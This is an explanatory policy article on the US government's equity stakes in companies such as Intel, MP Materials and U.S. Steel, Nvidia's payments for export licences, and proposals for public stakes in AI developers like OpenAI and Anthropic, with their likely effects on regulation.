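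The drawback is that MP's profits now depend on a government contract. Lincicome complains that the price floor was well above the market rate. In a filing that Sandler quotes, MP warned investors that the department would need to secure more funds to meet its obligations, and that officials or courts might change or undo the arrangement.

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion in June 2025, the administration allowed the sale on the condition that the government receive a golden share, which lets it veto major business decisions. The Cato Institute describes this as control without a direct financial stake. The arrangement resembles the 1 percent holdings that Chinese regulators use to supervise internet companies.

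Within months, the administration used its new veto to stop U.S. Steel from ending production at an old plant in Illinois. Workers there kept their jobs, and Nippon will cover any losses at the plant. An official with a veto like this can be generous because someone else pays. At Intel, the government, as a shareholder, loses money itself if it forces the company into a bad decision.

The Commerce Department has based more than a dozen of the 2026 chip and quantum computing deals on the CHIPS Act. These deals are closer to venture capital than the others, since quantum computing is mostly still at the research stage. One of the first deals of this type was with xLight, a start-up working on better light sources for the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Cato Institute reported a preliminary agreement for a stake in late 2025, and the company is due to test a prototype in 2028.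 Such investments will often fail even when officials choose well, so it will take years to judge them, and a few failures would be only weak evidence that officials chose badly.

Some other contracts have unusual terms. The Defense Department has a warrant to buy a further 3.75 percent of Trilogy Metals, a mining company with projects in Alaska, for one cent a share. Another part of the warrant takes effect only if someone builds a road to the area. The road needs federal permits, so the government has a financial interest in whether it grants them. The government can also force Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors, to sell shares to the public if the company's value passes $30 billion.

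### Deals between private companies

The government has influenced Intel's business mostly through what Sandler calls brokering. In August 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited the White House to ask for a tariff exemption. Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Apple's chips made in Intel's factories. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel. The announcement reportedly surprised Intel's executives, and it added tens of billions of dollars to Intel's value in a day, though the deal was still unconfirmed in August 2026.

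Owning a tenth of Intel gave the president a reason to pressure Apple, and a profit to boast about afterwards. The share purchase gave the government no right to do this, but any president could have pressured Apple because it imports most of what it sells.

Nvidia and SpaceX have also announced partnerships with Intel, reportedly under White House pressure. Nvidia paid $5 billion for its Intel shares, which were worth about $12 billion in November 2026, so the investment was profitable even if it was extorted. The Japanese investor SoftBank put $2 billion into Intel within days of the first leaks about the government's stake. Lincicome suspects SoftBank of currying favour, which is plausible but hard to prove, because the shares were also cheap.

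Sandler's other examples include the sale of TikTok to a group involving Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, and a $5 billion investment in a Philadelphia shipyard by Hanwha, a Korean conglomerate, under pressure from American trade negotiators. Earlier presidents brokered deals too. The Treasury pushed JPMorgan to take over the failing bank Bear Stearns in 2008, and the Biden administration encouraged Korean shipbuilders to buy American yards. Sandler finds that the recent deals are more frequent and more detailed, even covering where a company should create jobs.

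### Payments for permission to export

Nvidia has also had to negotiate over exports. It makes the chips that most AI developers use, and it needs a licence to sell the better ones to China, because Washington worries about their military uses. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It reversed itself that summer, after Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. (Sandler writes "profits", but other accounts agree on revenue, which is a much larger sum.)

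Later that year Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, in exchange for 25 percent of the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump started at 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25 (transcript quoted in Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that Trump had asked how different percentages would affect sales (Bardella, 2026, *THE AGENDA*).

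The government seems to have collected very little money. Teter testified that Nvidia had paid nothing under the 15 percent arrangement. The company's position was that the law forbids charging for export licences. According to Representative Gregory Meeks's account of the testimony, reported in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026), the administration therefore turned to a 25 percent tariff for the H200. A tariff is a tax on imports, but the government can apply one to these sales because Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan. It can send them through the United States on their way to China and tax them as they arrive.

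The tariff has applied to few chips so far. The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies, and at an assumed $30,000 each, a quarter of the proceeds would be a little over $4 billion. But Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was holding up the sales. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that China granted case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). It is unclear how much the US government has collected in total, though AMD may have paid something.

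How the government obtained these payments matters even if they remain small. Export controls are supposed to depend on whether a chip in Chinese hands would endanger the United States, and a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less dangerous. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, objected to the first deal on these grounds, saying the country should not gamble with its security to raise revenue. A defender could answer that risk is a matter of degree and that the public may as well earn something from a sale if its risk is tolerable, but that argument works only if officials judge the risk before they set the price.

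Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us" and put the market at about $100 billion a year. So the arrangement also fits the definition of a rent that a firm shares with the official who grants it, much as Weber's tax farmer did with his ruler. Sandler puts the $100,000 fee for a skilled worker's H-1B visa in the same category, but the comparison is weaker because employers can look up the visa fee without meeting the president.

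### Wartime, 2008 and the CHIPS Act

American governments have owned companies before, usually in emergencies. During the Second World War, Washington built and owned a huge number of factories, many of which it sold when the war ended. In 2008 and 2009, the Treasury bought shares in hundreds of banks under the TARP rescue programme, and it came to own most of General Motors. The bank programme had standard terms, which any qualifying bank could read before applying. The General Motors rescue was negotiated for one company, like the recent deals, but General Motors was bankrupt, and the Treasury sold its last shares in 2013 at a loss of roughly $10 billion.

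The grants that Intel gave up were closer to the TARP bank programme. Companies competed for CHIPS Act money under published criteria. The Biden administration did not ask for shares, but it required large recipients to return part of any profit far above their forecasts. Sandler thinks this requirement was mainly meant to get honest forecasts from companies, and argues that only the current administration treats a financial return as an aim in its own right.

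He overstates the break a little. When the government guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler around 1980, it took warrants in return and made more than $300 million on them once Chrysler recovered. Other rich democracies have permanent state investors, such as Bpifrance in France and the National Wealth Fund in Britain. Congress has also raised the Development Finance Corporation's investment ceiling from $60 billion to $205 billion and widened its power to buy shares, so not all of this is presidential improvisation.

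Still, the United States has no good precedent for buying into dozens of companies in peacetime, negotiating each deal separately, with no plan to sell. Intel was struggling in 2025 but was not about to fail, and several of the other companies had barely started.

### The case for the stakes and the critics' reply

Officials have given two main reasons for these deals, security and money. Lutnick presented the Intel deal as a way to strengthen national security and keep the country dominant in AI, and the rare-earth deals followed China's demonstration that it could cut off the supply. On money, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government should create "assets for the American people rather than debt". Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, described the Intel stake as something like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund, a state fund that invests on the public's behalf.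 Trump called the Intel deal "super American" in reply to people who had called it un-American, according to The Patriot Post's *The Government Is Investing in Companies Now* (2026).

The security argument is strong for rare earths, where a single foreign supplier can cut prices or stop shipments at will. But it justifies the price floor and guaranteed purchases, which the Defense Department could have offered without owning shares. The financial argument for the shares is that taxpayers who bear the risk of a new mine or factory should get some of the profit. This does little to explain the choice of companies, since a government that only wanted a good return could buy small stakes in many companies and leave their managers alone.

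Lincicome replies to both that the stakes do harm that will not show up in the government's accounts. Once the state backs one company, lenders see its rivals as riskier and charge them more. Investors put money into whichever company they think Trump will buy a stake in next, instead of the one with the best product. Officials and their families may also have a financial interest in the deals. For example, Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm backs Vulcan Elements, a magnet start-up that received a $620 million loan from the Pentagon in a deal that gave the government a stake. This does not prove favouritism, but it is hard for Vulcan to show there was none when officials pick companies by negotiation.

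The critics disagree about the remedy. Lincicome wants Congress to make the government sell its shares. Sandler accepts that the country may need a state investor to compete with China, and wants Congress to set up an independent fund with professional managers and rules about when to sell.

In December 2026 Trump said he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia as well. *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026) reports that Bessent warned against it. The usual reasons for a government stake apply poorly to Nvidia, which is the most valuable company in the world and does not need the government's money. A 10 percent stake at the market price would cost the Treasury hundreds of billions of dollars. The government could offer Intel grants it had not yet paid, but for a stake in Nvidia it would have to find the money or offer something only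 a government can give, such as permission to sell better chips to China.

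## What stakes in AI developers have been proposed?

By early December 2026 the federal government had not acquired a stake in any AI developer. The proposals range from a voluntary gift of shares to a tax that would give the public half of every large AI company, but only the tax has become a bill.

### From OpenAI's paper to Trump's "I might"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promoted public ownership well before most politicians took an interest in it. Quartz (2026) reports that he raised it with Trump in person in early 2025. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI proposed a version of the idea in a policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. It would create a public wealth fund, a government-owned fund that holds shares for the public and may pay out the returns. The proposed fund could invest in AI developers and in companies that use their models, and pay citizens directly.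 OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory" and had not yet said how much it might contribute itself.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, announced on 2 June that he wanted to put a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies into such a fund. Three days later, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump said of the American public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution."

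Trump's cabinet had not agreed on how this would work. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Trump had promised a meeting with AI executives, but it had not yet taken place.

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company and wanted other American AI developers to give similar stakes. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the talks, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). A source told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

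Nobody had announced a deal by 28 September, when TIME interviewed Trump. He ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also repeated his inflated claim that the government had gained about $60 billion on Intel.

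Since then, the closest thing to public ownership has come from SpaceX. New Treasury rules let business owners give shares in their own companies to Trump Accounts, as long as the gift goes through a charity. In October SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, pledged 2 million shares, worth about $300 million (Lake, 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). In November the company and Musk each promised one share to every child in the country, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child*. At the price implied by Shotwell's pledge, the two shares would be worth about $300. Millions of children would become part-owners of xAI and SpaceX's rocket business, but the government would receive no stake.

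### What Anthropic has said

The case of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is less clear. After the report about OpenAI, an unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, as PYMNTS recounts in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic itself declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, though some headlines presented the source's claim as a denial by both sides.

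Other writers have counted Anthropic as a supporter of public funds. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* says Anthropic has endorsed ideas similar to OpenAI's, and Sanders's bill lists it among the industry leaders who favour an AI wealth fund. Both seem to rely on Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a blog post that collects suggestions from outside economists. One of its nine categories is national funds with stakes in AI, which it lists among the ideas for a future with dramatic job losses. The post says the proposals "don't necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions". So Sanders had little basis for writing that Anthropic "has proposed" a fund.

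In its June 2026 *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) calls for investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults, and wants policymakers to allow more ways of funding them, "including with equity in AI companies". It wants to start now, while unemployment is low, because the accounts need time to grow. It mentions AI sovereign wealth funds only as a possible policy if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case.

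These documents show that Anthropic supports individuals owning shares in AI companies through personal accounts. It has not endorsed a government stake in the company or publicly offered one.

### Six designs compared

| Proposal | Who gives or pays | Share | Voting rights | Who manages the holding | Who receives the returns | Must Congress act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper, April 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | A public wealth fund | Citizens, directly | Probably |
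| Trump administration's ideas, June | AI developers, voluntarily | No figure | Undecided | Trump Accounts or a sovereign wealth fund | Children or the wider public | Depends on the design |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Various sources, including shares in AI companies | No figure | Undecided | Personal investment accounts | Account holders | Yes, to cover adults |
| Sanders's bill, June | AI companies, through a tax paid in new shares | 50% | Half of every class of shares | A seven-member commission | The public, through payments and services | Yes |
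| OpenAI's reported offer, July | OpenAI, and rivals if they agree | 5% each | Not reported | A public wealth fund | The public | Probably |
| SpaceX and Musk's pledge, November | SpaceX and Musk | Two shares per child | Not reported | Trump Accounts | Children | No |

The blank spots matter more than they might seem to. A 5 percent stake with no votes, held by a fund that no official controls, would be little more than a source of income. If the same shares came with votes and sat with the Commerce Department, the government would be one of OpenAI's larger shareholders. (Chinese state investors own roughly 5 percent of DeepSeek, nearly all of it without votes, and they paid for it.)

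Only Sanders has specified these details. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. It covers developers of large models and makers of AI chips, data centres and advanced robots, so Nvidia would also owe a 50% stake in itself. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the tax would apply only to the AI business.

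The company would pay by issuing new shares of every class, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes, because the government would get half of those too. Half of the votes is just short of a majority, but it is enough to block any decision that needs one.

A commission would cast those votes, electing as many directors as they allowed. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. The members' goals would include worker welfare, public safety, environmental sustainability and solvency, and the directors they chose could put these goals ahead of profit without being liable to other shareholders. Sanders wants this control at least as much as the money. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion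 AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down".

Congress has not passed the bill. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

### What 5 percent of OpenAI would pay each person

OpenAI's latest reported valuation is $852 billion, from a funding round in March 2026. A 5 percent stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of the roughly 342 million residents of the United States. If the fund earned 5 percent a year and paid out all its earnings, each person would receive about $6 a year.

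The Next Web reports that OpenAI's fund would be loosely modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend ($1,000 in 2025). Alaska can afford this because it has a large fund and fewer than a million people. A national fund earning a 5 percent return would need about $6.8 trillion, or 160 times OpenAI's reported offer, to pay every American $1,000 a year.

The stake would be worth more if OpenAI kept growing and its rivals joined in. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is $60 billion. That is still only about $175 per resident. A share-price fall like Intel's after June 2026, of about 60 percent, would cut the $125 to $50.

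Sanders gets to $1,000 per resident by taking a half stake in each company on a much longer list. His office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion, and 5 percent of that, divided among all residents, is a little over $1,000 each. I doubt that the fund could pay this at first. The estimate uses current valuations, which would probably drop once investors learned of the tax. The bill would also let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year without requiring the fund to sell any shares. Fast-growing AI companies rarely pay large dividends, so the fund could be worth trillions and still have very little cash to hand out.

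His office adds that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fall in their value would still shrink the fund and everyone's payment.

### Who pays when a company issues new shares

A company can give away new shares without spending cash, but its existing owners bear the cost through dilution, meaning that each owns a smaller fraction of the company.

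Suppose a developer is worth $950 million and has 950 million shares, each worth $1. Its founder owns 190 million of them, or 20 percent. The company then gives a public fund 50 million new shares, or 5 percent of the new total of one billion. The company receives no money for them, so it is still worth $950 million, and each share is now worth 95 cents. The founder's stake falls to 19 percent, and its value falls from $190 million to $180.5 million. If an investor had bought the new shares for $50 million, the founder's stake would also have fallen to 19 percent, but it would still be worth $190 million because the company would have gained the cash.

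The company would have to issue 950 million new shares to give the fund the 50 percent stake that Sanders proposes. The founder would be left with 10 percent, worth $95 million.

Sanders's bill would also apply the tax to all later share issues, including shares for employees. Whenever a company sold a new share to an investor, it would have to give the fund another one for free. The fund would therefore gain about $50 in value for every $100 the company raised, at the expense of the private owners. AI developers raise enormous sums by selling shares, so this rule might hurt them more over time than the initial tax. They could borrow instead, but lenders are wary of companies that lose money.

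If OpenAI gave away a 5 percent stake, a charity would bear part of the cost. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, held about $140 billion in OpenAI shares at the end of 2025, plus rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. Five percent of those shares is worth about $7 billion, while the foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year.

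The SpaceX pledge combines new and existing shares. In *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, Lin (2026) explains that the company will issue new shares for its half, so all of its investors will share the cost. Musk's half will come from his own holding, but not before June 2027, when he is first allowed to sell or transfer his shares.

### The case for a stake

The main argument for these stakes is that AI may move income from workers to the owners of AI companies, in which case people who live on wages would need to become owners too. Altman has argued that a financial stake is the best way for the public to share in the gains, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Anthropic adds that the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, so the government would collect a shrinking share of a growing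 economy just as more people needed its help.

This is a good reason to share the gains, but it does not show that the government needs to own stock to do so. The government already collects 21 percent of corporate profits in income tax. A 5 percent stake gives its owner 5 percent of after-tax profits, so it is worth about as much as raising a company's tax rate by four percentage points. Congress could raise the rate for every company by a published rule, without negotiating with any of them.

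Shares have one advantage over a profits tax. AI developers may lose money for years while their value rises sharply, and a profits tax would collect nothing in that time. A shareholder benefits from the increase immediately, at least on paper.

Trump has put more weight on public consent. In June he argued that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success, and that a stake "would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). AI companies do face public opposition. TIME cited polling in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres. But $6 a year is unlikely to persuade many people to accept a data centre nearby, let alone the loss of their jobs.

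Supporters also argue that the public has already contributed to AI and deserves a return. This argument was fairly strong for Intel, which was receiving billions of dollars in grants. OpenAI has had no comparable grant, so the argument has to rest on less direct support, such as federally funded research or the writing, art and code that developers used to train their models. Sanders relies on the training material, which he says a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen". If he is right, the people with the best claim to compensation are those whose work the developers used, and many of them live outside the United States and would receive nothing from a fund for American residents.

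### Shares as political protection

The obvious worry about a voluntary donation is that OpenAI expects something in return. Ethan Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*, the Financial Times report described the donation as a way to secure good relations with the administration and limit political damage.

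The suspicion is understandable because, in the week before the report, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. A government order had also led Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models. A company about to sell shares to the public would give up a good deal to avoid such interruptions. Axios noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to hold back an OpenAI model.

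However, Altman had been promoting the idea for more than a year by then, so OpenAI did not invent it in response to that dispute. The government also lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models two days before the Financial Times' story, and there is no sign that Anthropic gave it any shares. That is only weak evidence that developers can get fair treatment without giving the government shares, because it lifted the restrictions within weeks and outsiders don't know all of its reasons.

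OpenAI could have more than one reason for wanting its rivals to give 5 percent too. If they all gave, no developer would have a special claim on the government's goodwill. But OpenAI would also avoid being the only company to dilute its owners' shares, and any rival that refused would have to explain to the president why it was giving less than OpenAI.

A law that took the same percentage from every developer above a certain size would remove most of this worry, because no company could claim credit for a contribution it was required to make. Sanders's bill would do this, though on terms no developer would accept voluntarily. If companies instead negotiate donations with the White House, the president could later favor those that gave.

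## How would a stake change the way the government treats AI developers?

The federal government can already do serious harm to an AI developer without owning any of it. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the military use them for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its free speech rights, but that a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and it warns investors that it could lose customers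 because of the dispute.

Officials can refuse export licences or hold back a new model, as they did with OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. A 5 percent shareholding would add little to these powers. It would mostly change the government's motives, because the government would gain or lose money as the developer's value changed.

### Votes and income at Anthropic

Anthropic has thoroughly separated its shares' voting rights from their income. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

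| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
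| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Buyers of Class A shares will usually be unable to change the result of a vote, according to a passage of the filing quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A government with a tenth of the Class A shares would have about 5 percent of the votes. If it bought all of them, it would still lose to the founders' single share. That share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining at the company, but the trust would still choose most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

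Votes are a poor measure of influence, though. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they have influence because they supply much of its computing power. The government is in a similar position as a regulator and a very large customer.

An official could not change what Anthropic's models say or do by voting the government's shares. That would take a special right, such as the board seat and content review that Chinese regulators have sought with their 1 percent stakes. Without such a right, the official would have to rely on threats unrelated to ownership, as the Pentagon did. A stake could still make government pressure harder to challenge in court. Anthropic was able to sue over a public order and a formal designation, but a private request from a shareholder would leave a court much less to examine.

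Anthropic has also put about 5 percent of the company, in non-voting shares, into its own Public Benefit Fund. That is the same fraction OpenAI reportedly offered the government, but officials hold none of the fund's shares.

### Would the government go easy on a company it partly owns?

Zhang argues in The Wire China that a government with a stake in an AI developer may hesitate to act against it on safety, antitrust or content. This would require the officials who make or enforce the rules to care about the value of the shares, or to answer to someone who does.

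A stake would give the government almost no financial reason to hold back on fines. If it owned 5 percent of OpenAI and fined the company $1 billion, the Treasury would collect the billion and the public's shares would lose about $50 million in value. But if a safety rule delayed OpenAI's next model and that cut the company's $852 billion valuation by a tenth, the government's stake would lose about $4.3 billion. A law that made developers pay for harm their models cause could have a similar effect. These losses would not reduce any agency's budget, but they might matter to a president who boasts about his Intel gains in interviews.

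Antitrust raises a different problem. A fund that owned 5 percent of every large developer would have no reason to prefer one over another, but it would lose money if they competed hard. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would benefit their customers but hurt any investor that owned part of both.

The best American evidence on leniency comes from comparing public and private organisations that do the same job under the same law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared about 4,100 power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013, controlling for factors including size, past violations and local income. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were about 9 percent more likely than private ones to be breaking the air rules, and about 20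 percent more likely to be serious violators. Public water utilities committed 14 percent more health violations than private ones and 29 percent more testing and reporting violations.

Regulators were also about 20 percent less likely to fine publicly owned power plants and hospitals that broke the rules than private ones. They were 1 percent less likely to impose any sanction on public violators under the air law and 3 percent less likely to take formal action against them under the water law, but neither difference was statistically significant.

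These results apply only loosely to AI developers, because governments, most of them local, owned the public facilities outright. Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers have to get the money for compliance through politics, and that a fine on a public agency punishes the same public that the regulator serves. OpenAI would still be a private company trying to make a profit if the government owned 5% of it. Their argument that regulators hesitate to punish a body they rely on for an essential service might carry over. But the government could come to rely on a developer's models without owning any shares.

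Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions from the study, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Earnhart and Jacobson differ from the study on one point in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, suggesting that managers at publicly owned wastewater plants may respond more strongly to enforcement, for reasons other than money.

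European phone companies are a closer match, since many governments kept part of the shares after opening the market. New competitors had to pay the old company a regulated price to connect calls to its network. They paid more where the state owned more of the old company, but the effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government. *Regulation and state ownership*, a study of the same industry from 2000 to 2004, notes that earlier research had found both advantages and disadvantages in partly state-owned companies.

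General Motors is the American case critics cite most. The government owned most of the company after its 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position and affect the airbags. The recall covered 2.2 million vehicles by the end of March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* (2014). Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reports that critics of the rescue asked whether regulators had ignored the defect while taxpayers owned the company.

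The safety regulator declined to open an investigation in 2007, when the government owned no part of GM, and again in 2010, when it held a stake. A weak regulator explains both decisions better than ownership does. Steinzor (2015) describes members of both parties berating the agency, which had also been lax with Toyota.

### Who would expect a rescue?

Zhang also worries that a stake would make AI developers "too big to fail", meaning investors would expect the government to save them. In 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing infrastructure. She soon said OpenAI was not seeking one, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

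Some people think the offer of shares has the same purpose. In the podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (Patterson and Mallaby), Sebastian Mallaby argues that Sam Altman wants to show investors that the government is on OpenAI's side, so that they will buy its shares when it goes public. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, had just said that OpenAI had plenty of access to capital.

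A stake creates this expectation only if lenders believe that the government would rescue a developer because it owned shares. But the government owned no part of the insurer AIG when it decided to rescue it in 2008. It acted because AIG's failure would have brought down other firms, and it took almost 80 percent of the company as one of the conditions of the rescue.

AI developers are becoming dangerous to their creditors in the same way, with or without a state shareholder. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If it could not pay, the companies building data centres for it would be in trouble too. (Anthropic is not close to this. It has $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.)

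Bond prices suggest that state ownership matters most when a company is already in difficulty. *Government ownership and the cost of debt* (Borisova, Fotak and colleagues, 2015) examined the extra interest that listed companies in 43 countries paid on their bonds from 1991 to 2010. Companies with state shareholders generally paid more than others, which the paper attributes to distorted investment decisions. But they paid less during financial crises, or when they were more likely to be in distress, because lenders expected the state to help.

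*Does Government Ownership Affect the Cost of Debt?* (Borisova and Megginson, 2011), an earlier study of privatised companies, found that state ownership had a very small benefit on average. Each one-point drop in the percentage owned by the state was associated with an interest rate about 0.0075 percentage points higher. At that rate, a 5 percent stake would save a developer less than $4 million a year on $10 billion of debt. The saving could be much larger if the developer were running out of money, which is also when a rescue would cost taxpayers the most.

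### Contracts, licences and rivals

A government that owns part of a developer has a reason to send it business. Mallaby describes the government in this role as "your chief salesperson", as when Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed Apple to use Intel's factories. Officials can do this only if they can choose suppliers freely or pressure private buyers. They can do some of both, since Trump told every agency to drop Anthropic's models even without a financial interest in a rival.

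Export decisions are harder to keep separate from the shares. In *Evaluating a new tool*, Datta imagines that Intel designs an advanced chip that Chinese companies want to buy. The government's shares would rise if it allowed the exports, even if they were bad for national security. Officials would face the same conflict if they had to decide which foreign customers could use OpenAI's most capable models.

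Datta also points out that Intel's share price mostly follows its design business, which is very profitable. The reason for the deal was Intel's factories, which lost more than $10 billion in 2025. A stake in an AI developer would have a similar flaw, because its value would follow the company's expected profits, which a developer can raise by testing its models less carefully.

Companies without a state shareholder might suffer even if officials did nothing to favor companies that had one. Datta warns that they could feel pressure to offer the government shares to keep up. This seems most likely among developers that need government contracts or large loans. Equal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would not help a start-up trying to compete with all three. Datta gives an example from rare earths, where the government's backing of MP Materials could crowd out Niron Magnetics, a start-up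 whose magnets need no rare earths.

### What could the public gain from being an owner?

The best argument for a stake with votes is that an owner can act where no rule applies. Regulators mostly enforce rules written before a problem arose, and AI changes faster than legislatures can update them. A director learns about a company's plans before outsiders do, and can object to a model's release even if it would break no law. During the Depression, according to Datta, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, used its voting rights in banks to limit pay and replace officers.

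The American government was much more timid after 2008. *The U.S. as "Reluctant Shareholder"* (Black 2010) takes its title from the Obama administration's description of itself. The administration promised not to run the companies day to day and to vote only on a few major matters, such as the choice of directors. But it had already pushed out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009, when it was the company's lender and did not yet control its shares.

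The public could get some of these benefits without ownership. Congress can give inspectors the right to enter companies and examine their models, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to accept evaluators embedded inside the company. A shareholder vote would help only with decisions that inspectors can't stop. But a government that can vote to delay a dangerous model can also vote to change the model's political answers, and any arrangement that prevents such political interference will usually prevent the government from delaying the model too. Supporters of public ownership therefore have to decide whether they care more about delaying dangerous models or preventing political interference.

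### The president's own shares

Trump also has a private interest in many of the companies his administration regulates. In May 2026 he disclosed 3,711 trades from the first three months of the year. DeHaven (2026) notes in *Trump's Personal Investments and Government by Deal* that 15 involved Nvidia, six Intel and seven Boeing. Unlike his predecessors, Trump has neither sold his holdings nor put them in a blind trust, where an independent trustee would invest without telling him what he owned. The main federal conflict-of-interest law does not cover presidents.

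Most of the trading looks automatic. Lee, Ngo and colleagues (2026) found in *Trump’s 3,711 trades point to multiple stock-market strategies* that many trades fell on days when major stock indexes changed their membership, or when the market dropped and investors could sell at a loss to reduce their taxes. One investment manager they interviewed calculated that the stocks traded overlapped by about 90 percent with the Russell 3000, a broad index of American companies. This fits the Trump Organization's explanation that outside firms manage the money, largely by computer, and that neither Trump nor his family has any input.

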